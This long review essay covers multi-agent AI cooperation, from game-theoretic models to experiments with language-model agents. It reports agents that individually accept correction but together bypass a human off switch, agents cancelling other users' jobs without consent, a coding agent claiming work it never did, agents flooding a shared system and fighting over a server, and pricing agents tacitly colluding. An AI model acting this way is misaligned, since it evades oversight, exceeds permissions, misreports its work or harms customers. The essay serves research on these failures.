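The remainder matters because loyal, competent and cooperative agents can still make a poor trade-off. For example, they might give one user's slight preference the same weight as another's urgent need. The result would be Pareto-optimal, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse, but the users' total welfare could be higher.

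Collective alignment limits how good the best compromise can be. Each car would ideally get 6, but the best available average is 4. A second inequality shows that this gap shrinks to zero as collective alignment approaches 1.

Sourbut and colleagues conclude that solving all four problems is, in general, necessary and sufficient for good outcomes. The theorem supports sufficiency, as long as the agents also weigh the principals' interests correctly. Necessity holds only in a looser sense, because one failure can cancel another. For example, a car that took the beachfront by mistake would raise the average from 3 to 4. Sourbut and colleagues also prove that in some games, the only equilibrium is ideal for everyone, but small errors by each agent can bring the group close to its worst possible result.

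They tested the theory on random games with about ten outcomes, holding three measures at 0.9 while varying the fourth. The principals' average welfare rose with each measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attributed to small games being easy to coordinate in. The pattern held in games with up to a thousand outcomes, although the theoretical limit became less informative. Random payoffs lack the structure of a road network or a market, so these results don't show which failure will matter most in practice.

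To apply these measures to real systems, researchers must estimate them from data. Sourbut and colleagues assume that the data include how much each outcome was worth to every agent and principal. Alignment is then fairly easy to estimate by comparing the payoffs. Capability is harder, because it depends on outcomes that the agents could have reached but didn't. Their method requires observing the agents both alone and together, and it gives only upper limits. For an individual agent, it compares the agent's payoff with the best recorded payoff when the others behaved the same way. For the group, it compares the worst recorded welfare with the best. In practice, even alignment may be impossible to estimate, because a log can record which meeting an assistant booked but not how much its user valued the meeting.

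### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

Safety researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove that agents that are corrigible individually can be incorrigible as a group.

They build on a model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. An agent can act, wait for a human's approval, or switch itself off. It doesn't know how much the action is worth to the human. Waiting lets the human stop a harmful action, but the human sometimes makes mistakes and may stop a good one. Suppose the agent's belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a larger $\beta$ means a more error-prone human. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the agent is willing to wait exactly when

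$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

If $\sigma$ and $\beta$ are both 1, the agent waits for approval when its estimate is between −0.5 and 0.5. It is confident enough to act without approval when the estimate is higher, and it switches itself off when the estimate is lower.

In the main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager can stop either. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of a shared budget and the second gets 60%. The table shows what each agent expects, with the first agent's figure first.

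| | Second agent acts | Second agent waits | Second agent switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| First agent waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| First agent switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent is off, each agent prefers to wait, because it expects a payoff of 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting. But if both are waiting, the first can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching its campaign without approval. The second then does better by acting too, because it expects 0.10 instead of 0.03. Both agents acting is the only equilibrium in which neither randomises, and both expect less from it than from waiting together. If an agent waits, the manager can choose to run only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money.

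Each agent considers how much its action adds to what the other is already doing. If the second campaign is running, launching the first moves 40% of the budget from a campaign that the first agent expects to lose 0.48 to one it expects to earn 0.48, for an expected gain of 0.384. The variance of that gain is 0.32, so the agent would wait only if the expected gain were 0.16 or less.

If the profits from the two campaigns added up, each campaign would contribute the same amount whether or not the other ran. Agrawal and colleagues prove that any number of corrigible agents remain corrigible together under this condition. A small departure from it can change the result. On its own, an agent that expects 0.4 from its campaign will wait. If the other campaign is already running and the two together earn an extra 0.15, the agent expects to add 0.55, so it acts.

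The model has one human overseer and two agents that choose at the same time without communicating. Each agent's beliefs are fixed and known to the other. The agents can bypass the off switch, and the overseer makes mistakes. If the overseer always chose the best option, waiting would be at least as good as acting. The advertising agents' estimates of 0.48 are close to the limit of 0.5, so neither had much reason to wait even when alone. Agrawal and colleagues say the failure also appears with many other ways of combining payoffs, so it doesn't depend on this budget rule.

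In a simpler example from an earlier version by Agrawal and colleagues, two nations' AI systems respond to a cyber threat. Each gets 6 if both wait for approval and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system should therefore do whatever it expects the other to do. A hotline between the nations might be enough to keep both waiting, but a promise would not be enough for the advertising agents, because the first agent would gain by breaking it.

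According to Anderson, a group of agents may lack safety properties that all its members have, such as corrigibility and monitorability, the ease with which people can check what a system is doing.

### Why agents miss deals that both would prefer

The advertising agents disagreed about the facts but had the same goal. Agents with different goals usually have to reach a deal, and several obstacles can stop them even when a deal would benefit both sides.

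One reason is private information. Suppose a seller values a van at \$4,000. The buyer values it at either \$5,000 or \$9,000, and only the buyer's agent knows which. The seller's agent thinks the two are equally likely and can make one final offer. If it asks for \$5,000, it will certainly sell and gain \$1,000. If it asks for \$9,000, it will sell half the time and gain \$2,500 on average. A loyal agent therefore asks for \$9,000, and half the time there is no sale, even though a price of \$4,500 would have suited both sides. The buyer's agent can't prevent this by saying that its limit is \$5,000, because it would say the same if the limit were \$9,000.

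Better bargaining rules can't fully remove this obstacle. In 1983, Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each privately know how much they value an item, and either might value it more, no voluntary scheme without an outside subsidy can guarantee every worthwhile sale. Agents trained to bargain harder may also reach fewer deals. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) cites a 2017 experiment by Lewis and colleagues in which an agent trained by reinforcement learning reached agreement with people less often than one that imitated human negotiators.

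Another obstacle is the inability to commit, which is why the cars' coin toss fails. But the ability to commit can also cause trouble. Suppose two companies' agents must divide 100 hours on a shared supercomputer. Each can demand 60 hours or settle for 40. If both settle, they split the remaining 20 hours and get 50 each. If both demand 60, the dispute freezes the queue until most of the time is gone, and each gets 10.

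| | Second agent demands 60 | Second agent settles for 40 |
|---|---|---|
| First agent demands 60 | 10, 10 | 60, 40 |
| First agent settles for 40 | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

If one agent visibly locks in a demand for 60, the other's best reply is to settle for 40, so each has a reason to commit first. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes a race in which two AIs each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. If both agents did this in the supercomputer example, each company would get 10 hours, while any other result would have given it at least 40.

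Threats work in a similar way. An agent might threaten to freeze the queue unless it gets 60 hours. Carrying out the threat would hurt both companies, so the other agent has little reason to believe it unless the first agent has committed to following through. If the first agent has done so and the other has committed never to give in to threats, the queue freezes.

Agents can fail to agree even when neither is trying to exploit the other. Suppose two companies share a computer. One paid 60% of its cost, and the other has 60% of the urgent work. If the first company's agent thinks shares should follow contributions and the second's thinks they should follow need, each will demand 60% of the computer's time. Refusing unfair offers is often sensible, because an agent that accepts anything will attract low offers. But when two agents have different standards of fairness, each may refuse an offer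 the other considers generous.

### Programs that read each other

Theorists have proposed several ways around these obstacles, mostly for agents that can inspect each other and make binding commitments. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea of conditional commitment to Schelling's work on bargaining in 1956. Tennenholtz applied it to computer programs in 2004 and called the result program equilibrium. It would work as follows for the dinner assistants:

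1. Each user submits a program that can read the other program's source code before choosing.
2. Both users submit the same program, which waits if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise books everything.
3. The programs match, so both wait, and each user gets 3.
4. A user who submits any other program faces an opponent that books everything, and so gets at most 1.

Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even if the assistants meet only once.

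The main weakness is that an extra space in one program is enough to stop the two from cooperating, and developers who work separately are unlikely to write identical code. Later theorists have designed more tolerant programs, such as one that cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) analyses twelve programs in a prisoner's dilemma, including one of this kind called DupocBot. Two players who both use DupocBot always cooperate. But the twelve programs also allow an equilibrium in which both players cooperate with a probability of only 11/18, so the players still have to settle on the better equilibrium.

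More tolerant programs still have to see how the other side works. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) assume that each side can fully see the other's true operating procedures, and they found that even the outcomes of single games could be counterintuitive. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that revealing source code may be impractical. The problem is harder for language models, because a company is unlikely to show a competitor its model's parameters, and even someone who has all of them can't simply read them to learn what the model will do.

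### Making clashes less costly

Program equilibrium doesn't say how to divide the gains when agents want different deals. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, leave that question open and look for instructions that help every principal however the agents would have bargained. In the supercomputer example, the two companies could do the following:

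1. They forbid both agents from freezing the queue. If both agents demand 60, an arbitrator settles the dispute for a fee of 10 hours and gives each company 45.
2. They tell the agents to bargain as if arbitration were worth only 10 hours to each company, the same as a frozen queue.
3. The agents then face the same payoffs as before, so they make the same demands as before.

Nothing changes unless both agents demand 60 hours, in which case each company gets 45 instead of 10. The companies don't have to know how likely a clash is. A change that can make the principals better off and can't make any of them worse off is called a safe Pareto improvement.

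The second instruction is essential. If the agents valued arbitration at 45, each would do better by demanding 60, whatever the other did. They would clash every time, and a company whose agent used to win 60 hours would now get 45.

Most changes to a game are harder to judge. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether two people should play Chicken, which has the same structure as the supercomputer game, or receive \$5 each. The better choice depends on how they would play Chicken, and game theory has no agreed way to predict that.

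The main weakness is that there may be many safe Pareto improvements. The arbitrator could give one company 55 hours and the other 35, and both would still prefer this to getting 10. The companies can therefore bargain over the arbitrator's rule and fail for the same reasons as before. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* discusses this as the selection problem.

The method also assumes that agents play games with the same structure in the same way, an assumption that *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states formally. Language models may not, because they can respond to a game's description as well as its payoffs. The instructions also have to be verifiable. Otherwise, a company could secretly tell its agent the true value of arbitration and have it demand 60 every time, at the other company's expense.

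*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) develops safe Pareto improvements for programs that can read each other's code. The programs first compute what they would do by default. If the result is wasteful and both programs contain a suitable renegotiation rule, they replace it with an outcome that is better for both. Each agent can keep its original demands when facing an opponent that lacks such a rule.

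### Sharing secrets on conditions

DiGiovanni and Clifton deal with private information by letting each agent's program check the other's commitments before deciding what to reveal and how to act. In the van example, the seller's program could commit to a price \$400 below whatever limit the buyer's program proves. The buyer's program would reveal the buyer's limit only to a seller's program with that commitment. If the buyer's program proved no limit, the seller's program would price the van at \$9,000.

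A buyer with a limit of \$5,000 then pays \$4,600, and a buyer with a limit of \$9,000 pays \$8,600. Every sale takes place. Each buyer gains \$400 instead of nothing, and the seller's average gain rises from \$2,500 to \$2,600.

An agent can endanger itself by revealing private information unconditionally. In an example that DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt from research on war, one country offers to divide a disputed territory without knowing how strong the other's army is. If it thinks the other country is probably weak, it makes a low offer, and a strong country will fight instead of accepting. The strong country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point that the first country could attack. So it keeps them out, and the countries go to war. Conditional disclosure would let it admit the inspectors only if the first country has committed to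 an agreed division and to leaving the weak point alone.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents with these abilities can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure if the others tried to punish it. This includes outcomes with no waste, even in the situations Myerson and Satterthwaite studied. But many other outcomes are also possible, and the theorem doesn't determine which one the agents will choose.

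The main weakness is that the information must be verifiable. A bank can confirm how much money a buyer has, but nobody can easily certify how much the buyer wants the van. DiGiovanni and Clifton say current systems cannot provide the required transparency and commitment, and they treat their result as an upper limit on what advanced agents could achieve.

### Would capable agents solve these problems themselves?

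Failed bargains do a lot of harm, so a capable agent that serves its principal well has a strong reason to look for a better way to bargain. A safe Pareto improvement should be especially easy to accept because it leaves nobody worse off. DiGiovanni and Clifton think that computer systems could become much better than people at showing how they work and at making detailed conditional commitments. Sourbut and colleagues suggest that agents with better cooperative abilities would never face a true prisoner's dilemma, because they would already have changed the game, for example through a binding agreement. On this view, developers should focus on making each agent capable and loyal, and the agents will work out how to cooperate.

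The opposing argument is that intelligent, loyal agents can still fail at bargaining. The agent that asked \$9,000 for the van calculated correctly and served its principal. Greater intelligence doesn't settle whether to divide computer time by contribution or need, and an agent aligned with a stubborn principal may be stubborn too. Better technology for making commitments makes threats more believable as well as promises. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the principals trust their representatives' strategic abilities, and still find that the outcome can be improved.

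Timing weakens the optimistic argument. An agent, or the person instructing it, may lock in a demand before anyone has thought about renegotiation, and greater ability later can't undo a binding commitment. *Boomerang*, a proposed protocol, would impose a delay before commitments take effect. When the delay ends, each participant would confirm or withdraw its commitment, and could make that decision depend on what others had already decided. This would give two agents that both demanded 60 hours a chance to back down, but only if both had adopted the protocol beforehand.

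The optimistic argument is most convincing when agents can inspect each other before either commits and their principals have already agreed on how to handle a clash. Agents from rival developers are much less likely to meet these conditions, because each company has commercial reasons to keep its model secret and an incentive to commit first to gain a bargaining advantage.

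## Experiments on shared computers, budgets and code

In 2024, Piatti and colleagues published GovSim, which tests whether a group of language-model agents can use a common resource sustainably. GovSim scores agents by their payoffs in a game. Newer experiments give agents working tools and measure whether users' jobs get finished or their dinner orders get placed.

*Worse Together*, which Paliskara and colleagues published in October 2026, covers 77 scenarios in four environments:

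- **Token budget:** The agents of 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight allowance of tokens, the small units of text that a language model reads and writes.
- **Release queue:** Four programmers' agents share one or two test runners before a software release.
- **Clinic:** The agents of 17 to 52 callers book appointments in a calendar that is already full.
- **Group orders:** The assistants of 4 to 16 people fill in one food order, restaurant reservation or lodging booking.

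Paliskara and colleagues compared teams, in which each user has a separate agent, with a single coordinator agent that serves everyone. They tested up to five models per environment, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the two models they used in all four environments. The agents in these teams could message each other.

| Environment | What the percentage measures | Coordinator (Opus 5, Sonnet 5) | Team (Opus 5, Sonnet 5) |
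|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible plan | 64, 32 | 30, 12 |
| Release queue | Value of the changes released, compared with the best possible plan | 92, 93 | 81, 78 |
| Clinic | Urgent patients seen in time, with any displaced patient rebooked | 84, 74 | 71, 65 |
| Group orders | Orders that honour one user's special request | 88, 75 | 44, 37 |

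Without messages, the teams sharing a token budget scored only 7% and 2%, and the teams placing group orders rarely honoured the request.

The agents in a team had different users with different wishes, as independent systems do. But every team ran on a single model, so the experiments don't show what happens when agents from different developers meet. The coordinator is more useful as a benchmark than as a solution, because users who don't know or trust each other may refuse to share an agent. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that developers have mostly optimised agents to satisfy one dominant user.

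### Nobody takes charge of the budget

In one of the token-budget scenarios, four researchers have jobs that need 288 million tokens, and the budget is 100 million. Nadia's 40 jobs provide evidence for a launch decision on Monday. Viktor wants ten runs for a paper, though the later ones add less than the first few. Omar's jobs are routine checks, and Rosa says hers can wait until Friday. All of Nadia's jobs and half of Viktor's would together use 99 million tokens.

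However, every job starts automatically, and most take 15 hours. If no agent intervenes, the jobs use up the budget in a little over five hours, before any of them has finished, so at least one agent has to cancel jobs early. Any agent can cancel any job, including jobs that belong to other users.

In larger teams, most agents never did anything. The share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen for Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. Larger teams also wasted more tokens on jobs that never finished, and this waste was the factor most closely associated with their lower scores.

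Some agents that did act stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent. GPT and Qwen agents did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 agents did it 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. The score counts only the total value of finished work, not consent. An agent that cancels Rosa's job to save Nadia's may be carrying out the plan that all four users would have chosen, but Rosa's agent had no say in it. Paliskara and colleagues used Sonnet 5 to judge whether an agent had consent, and did not check its judgements against human ones.

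Adding a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, raised the Claude teams' scores at every team size. Scores rose even when the lead could only give advice. Teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator when their lead was told to rank jobs strictly by value for the resources they used. That comparison favours the lead, because every lead was told to spend tokens where they did the most good and not to aim for equal shares, whereas the coordinator was only asked to do its best for everyone.

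The release queue separates the effect of leadership from the effect of clear priorities. In its hardest scenario, four changes to a program need 130 minutes on the only test runner, but the release closes in 105 minutes. The best plan is to drop the least urgent change, a correction to some examples in the documentation, and release the other three, including a security fix. The table shows how much of the best plan's value the agents achieved.

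| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79% | 79% |
| Team | 65% | 55% |
| Team with a lead but no guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Team that knows the release manager's priorities | 97% | 67% |
| Team that knows the priorities and must drop the last change | 83% | 95% |

A lead without guidance made both teams perform worse. Opus 5 agents needed only the priority order to do well, while Sonnet 5 agents also needed a rule that the last change had to drop out. The last two arrangements had about five runs each, so their exact figures are uncertain.

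### Having the facts and failing to act on them

In the clinic, an agent can fit in an urgent patient only by moving a routine patient to another slot. In half of the scenarios, the facts that make a case urgent arrive in separate calls. For example, a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin phones to move next week's blood test. An hour later, his daughter phones about her inhaler and mentions that a dentist has just given her father an antibiotic. Together, these facts mean he needs a test today, but a different agent takes each call.

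For GPT-5.6-sol, almost all of the loss came from scattering the facts. When the facts were scattered, its teams succeeded with 57% of urgent patients and its coordinator with 93%. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, its teams succeeded with 93% and its coordinator with 97%.

Opus 5 teams trailed their coordinator by a similar amount in both conditions. At least one agent had every relevant fact by the end of the run for 80% of the patients the teams missed in the scattered scenarios. The agents often booked these patients for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Messages lowered the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 81% to 70%, probably because the agents could already share information through the patients' notes.

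The most effective fix was a set of three instructions: don't offer an urgent patient an alternative to a same-day visit, act on information even if it comes from another caller, and book the appointment before ending the call. These raised the success rate to 95% for Opus 5 teams and 92% for Sonnet 5 teams. Both rates are higher than the coordinators', but the coordinators didn't receive the instructions. However, Paliskara and colleagues had selected scenarios that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could handle well, which helps to isolate coordination problems but favours the coordinator in the original comparison.

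In the group orders, agents often acted without waiting for necessary information that was already on its way. In one scenario, four colleagues share a \$92 dinner budget. Darius, who has coeliac disease, has left his assistant a note saying that two plain gluten-free side dishes are enough for him and that the team should feed the others properly first. An order that follows the note costs \$91.90, which leaves too little for a generous assistant to buy him an expensive gluten-free meal instead.

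Across the 25 group-order scenarios, the agent that placed the order was sent the special request, or already had it, in 94–99% of cases. But the request was in the text the agent was working from in only 47–67% of cases, because the platform let agents place an order while messages were still waiting. Agents with the request in that text honoured it 56–68% of the time, compared with 19–36% for those without it.

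Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed orders with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With this rule, 73% of the orders succeeded for Opus 5 and 62% for Sonnet 5, compared with 46% and 30% in a plain rerun. Letting only a team lead place the order was no better than a plain rerun.

Written house rules helped less than the block. With rules against checking out early and changing other people's items without asking, Claude teams honoured the request about 60% of the time, well below the coordinators' rate. More than 90% of the harmful changes to other people's items still came before any message from the owner's assistant. The agents often broke rules they knew, which suggests that a platform should enforce such rules instead of relying on agents to follow them.

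Paliskara and colleagues are releasing every environment except the release queue as MAMUBench, a benchmark of 74 scenarios. Running each scenario once with a team of Opus 5 agents processes about 3.4 billion tokens, which they say is more than most researchers can afford.

### Programming in pairs

Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, tested pairs of agents on 652 programming tasks. A task works as follows:

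1. Two agents start from the same version of a real open-source program. Each has a different feature to add and can see only its own assignment.
2. The agents work on separate copies of the program and can send each other messages at any time.
3. The experimenters merge the two sets of changes and test both features. The pair passes only if both work.

The features are compatible, but they usually require changes to the same parts of the code. Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents passed about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the success rate of one agent adding both features. Averaged over five models, the drop from one agent to two was 30%. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell as groups grew, from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

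Messages made the agents' changes less likely to clash but did not significantly increase the number of tasks they passed. The agents were fairly good at agreeing which lines each would edit, but worse at agreeing what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided up the lines but never discussed the values their code would use, and they failed the task.

Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand and sorted them by cause:

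- **Expectation (42%):** One agent explained its plan clearly, and the other carried on as if it hadn't.
- **Commitment (32%):** An agent didn't do what it had promised. One said it would add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had finished, but the merged code didn't contain the check. Its partner had no access to its copy and couldn't have noticed.
- **Communication (26%):** The agents failed to exchange what they needed to know. In one case, an agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and got no reply.

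In another example, from Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), one agent warned that a planned change would cause a conflict, but its partner went ahead anyway.

Unlike agents in the bargaining problems that theorists study, the agents in CooperBench had nothing to gain by breaking promises, since neither could pass unless both features worked. Their failures are miscoordination, which better incentives would not have prevented. Both agents in a pair also ran on the same model, so the experiment measures how well similar agents can work together when both benefit from cooperating. Agents from rival developers would face the same practical difficulties and might also have reasons to withhold information.

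These were 2025 models, and later results are better. In May 2026, the project behind the benchmark, CooperBench (2026), reported that with GPT-5.5, a single agent passed 56% of the tasks and an ordinary pair passed 51%. The newer pairs could exchange code directly, so the smaller gap is not necessarily due to the model. Sharing code also caused a new kind of failure. In 32% of pairs, both agents ended up with identical code, usually because each had copied the other's work until only one of the two features was left.

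Pairs with more structure passed 61% of tasks, more than a single agent. In these pairs, one agent acted as lead and combined both features, and the two shared a task list and a scratchpad for notes. The scratchpad mattered most. Removing it cut the pass rate from 62% to 33% in a test on about 50 tasks. But the structured pairs took slightly longer than a single agent, because the lead spent about as long combining the work as the other agent spent writing its feature.

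### Groups of up to 80 agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with much larger groups. In one, between 10 and 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game together. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. All the agents in a group ran on the same Claude model and had the same goal.

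Anthropic measured how many of the agents' proposed changes made it into the game, and how far agents worked on the same files. The models fell into three groups:

| Models | Share of changes merged | Working on the same files |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Low in large groups | Some, but changes often clashed and agents abandoned them |
| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | High | Very little |
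| Sonnet 5 | High | Relatively common |

In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few of either were merged into the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this mostly by having each agent keep to its own files. This is a reasonable way to avoid clashes, but it doesn't help when the work can't be divided that way. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their changes merged.

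All the games were bad, with unplayable speeds and confusing interfaces. A high merge rate therefore shows that agents are not interfering with each other's work, but is weak evidence that the combined work is useful. Making one agent the chief executive made little difference, which fits the release queue finding that a leader without clear priorities is not enough.

Large groups do better when agents don't depend on each other's work. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws while sharing a forum. The Mythos Preview group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the group found were in places the separate agents had not been told to search. In the areas that both searched, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. A Google and MIT study of 180 experiments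 also found that results depended on the task, ranging from an 81% gain to a 70% loss when several agents replaced one, according to The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds*.

### When copies make the same choice

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents came online at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the code repository) named "mvp-game-loop". Nobody had suggested the name. An agent's choices depend on its model, the software around it and the information it has, so agents that share all three tend to make the same choice, even when they have countless options.

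Agents that choose alike can have correlated failures. Suppose each of ten agents has a 5% chance of choosing a faulty method. If their choices are independent, the chance that at least five fail is about 1 in 16,000. If they are copies that always choose alike, it is 1 in 20. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, so testing the agents one at a time would not reveal the difference.

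Similarity can be useful, as when drivers all pull to the same side for an ambulance, but it causes trouble when agents need to act differently from one another, as when they divide up work or take turns. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, more than half built one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar problems. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

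Shared resources are particularly vulnerable. In another experiment, Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about 1 in 20,000.

Anthropic attributes this failure to conformity, but incentives could explain it just as well. If other agents are flooding the queue, an agent that waits may never get a turn, so even very different agents might do the same. A fair test would compare a group of copies with a group of different models under the same rules. Anthropic doesn't report such a comparison, or how many agents took part. The distinction matters because using a variety of models would reduce correlated mistakes but not remove the incentive to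 flood the queue. Limiting how often each agent can make requests would help in both cases.

All of Anthropic's agents were Claude models. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different information and come from different developers, but it still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation. Even copies of the same model fought each other for control of a server when their tasks were incompatible.

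Anthropic suggests that a central forum where agents could agree on rules for using a resource might prevent some of these failures, depending on the agents' instructions and their model's tendency to collaborate. The agents that built the same kinds of program could already talk to each other.

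## Experiments on pricing and trading agents

Agents that share a computer or a budget do badly when they fail to cooperate, but sellers' agents can harm customers by cooperating, which raises prices. Researchers test for this in simulated markets, where they can calculate the price that competition should produce and compare it with the prices the agents choose.

### How sellers can keep prices high without an agreement

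Suppose two shops sell similar products that cost them \$1 each. Every day, 1,000 customers buy from one of the shops or buy nothing. Some customers prefer one shop's product, so a shop that charges slightly more than the other loses only some of its sales. If the shops charge $p_1$ and $p_2$ dollars, the first shop's share of the customers is

$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

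The 1 in the denominator stands for buying nothing. Several experiments below use this formula with these numbers. The table shows what each shop earns per day.

| Prices | First shop's profit | Second shop's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge \$1.47 | \$222 | \$222 |
| Both charge \$1.92 | \$337 | \$337 |
| First charges \$1.66, second charges \$1.92 | \$410 | \$202 |

The competitive price, \$1.47, is the Nash equilibrium. A monopolist who owned both shops would charge \$1.92, the joint-profit price. If the shops competed only once, \$1.92 would not hold, because either shop could earn \$410 by cutting its price to \$1.66.

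But the shops meet every day. Suppose each charges \$1.92 as long as the other does, and switches to \$1.47 for good if the other ever cuts its price. A shop that cuts its price gains \$73 on the first day and loses \$115 on every later day. If $\delta$ is how much a shop values a dollar tomorrow compared with a dollar today, the threat works when

$$\delta \ge \frac{410 - 337}{410 - 222} \approx 0.39$$

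Tacit collusion works as long as each shop expects the other to respond to a price cut. The threat of a temporary price war can also be enough if the shops are patient.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) use a similar model in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* to work out what weakens the threat. The arrangement breaks down unless both sellers are patient and each can see the other's price cuts. If the sellers noticed only half of all cuts, the required $\delta$ would rise from 0.39 to 0.56.

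### From learning algorithms to language models

In 2020, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello put Q-learning programs in this two-seller market. A Q-learning program estimates how much long-run profit each price will bring, tries different prices, and updates its estimates from the results. The programs could not communicate, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and then both returned to the high price.

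Researchers disagree about how much of this is coordination. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites work showing that prices can look collusive merely because the programs have not explored enough alternatives. Some economists doubted that firms would use Q-learning to set prices, because it needs long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit it.

Language models need no such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices in the same market for 300 rounds. A round worked as follows:

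1. Each agent received the prices, its own sales and its own profits from the last 100 rounds, along with notes it had written for itself.
2. It wrote new plans and insights for the next round, and set a price.
3. The demand formula, which the agents never saw, determined their sales.

Fish and colleagues instructed each agent to maximise its user's long-run profit. The instructions didn't mention collusion or price wars, or that the competitor was also a language model. They tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. The first repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, while the second pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both versions, but they were substantially higher with the first, and total profits came close to a monopolist's.

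To find out why, Fish and colleagues restarted the runs from an early round, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose a price again. In 3,024 such trials, prices rose by about 4 cents on average. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered them by about the same amount. The method also erased the agent's insights, but that can't explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects.

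The agents' actual retaliation was mild. With the first version of the instructions, when a competitor's price was 10 cents lower in one round, an agent's own price was only about 1 cent lower in the next. In the worked example, a shop that cut its price from \$1.92 to \$1.66 would still profit from the cut if the other shop responded this weakly. So prices may have stayed high more because the agents avoided risking a price war than because they punished price cuts. But the 1-cent figure is an average over ordinary price movements, and a large, deliberate cut might have provoked a stronger response.

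### Some models collude much more than others

Lee repeated the experiment with four sellers and four inexpensive models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 rounds. With four sellers, the competitive price is \$1.33 and the joint-profit price is \$2.05. The collusion index in the table is 0 if sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 if they earn as much as a monopolist would.

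| Sellers | Average price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | \$1.91 | 0.79 |
| Four Gemini | \$2.29 | 0.72 |
| Four DeepSeek | \$1.51 | 0.24 |
| Four GPT | \$2.62 | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | \$2.08 | 0.92 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | \$1.82 | 0.73 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | \$1.56 | 0.33 |
| One of each | \$1.41 | 0.02 |

The GPT agents' prices usually drifted so high that many customers stopped buying, which was bad for both the customers and the sellers. The agents' negative score therefore does not mean that they competed.

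Retaliation did little to keep prices high in this experiment. Every Gemini agent opened at \$3.00 and every Claude agent at \$2.50. They lowered their prices during the first 30 rounds and then almost stopped changing them. After that, they responded to a new undercut by cutting their own prices only about one time in five. DeepSeek agents took advantage of this in markets with Gemini, where they charged about 6 cents less and earned more. In four of the all-Gemini runs, the price stayed at \$3.00. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, although each seller earned less than half of the competitive profit.

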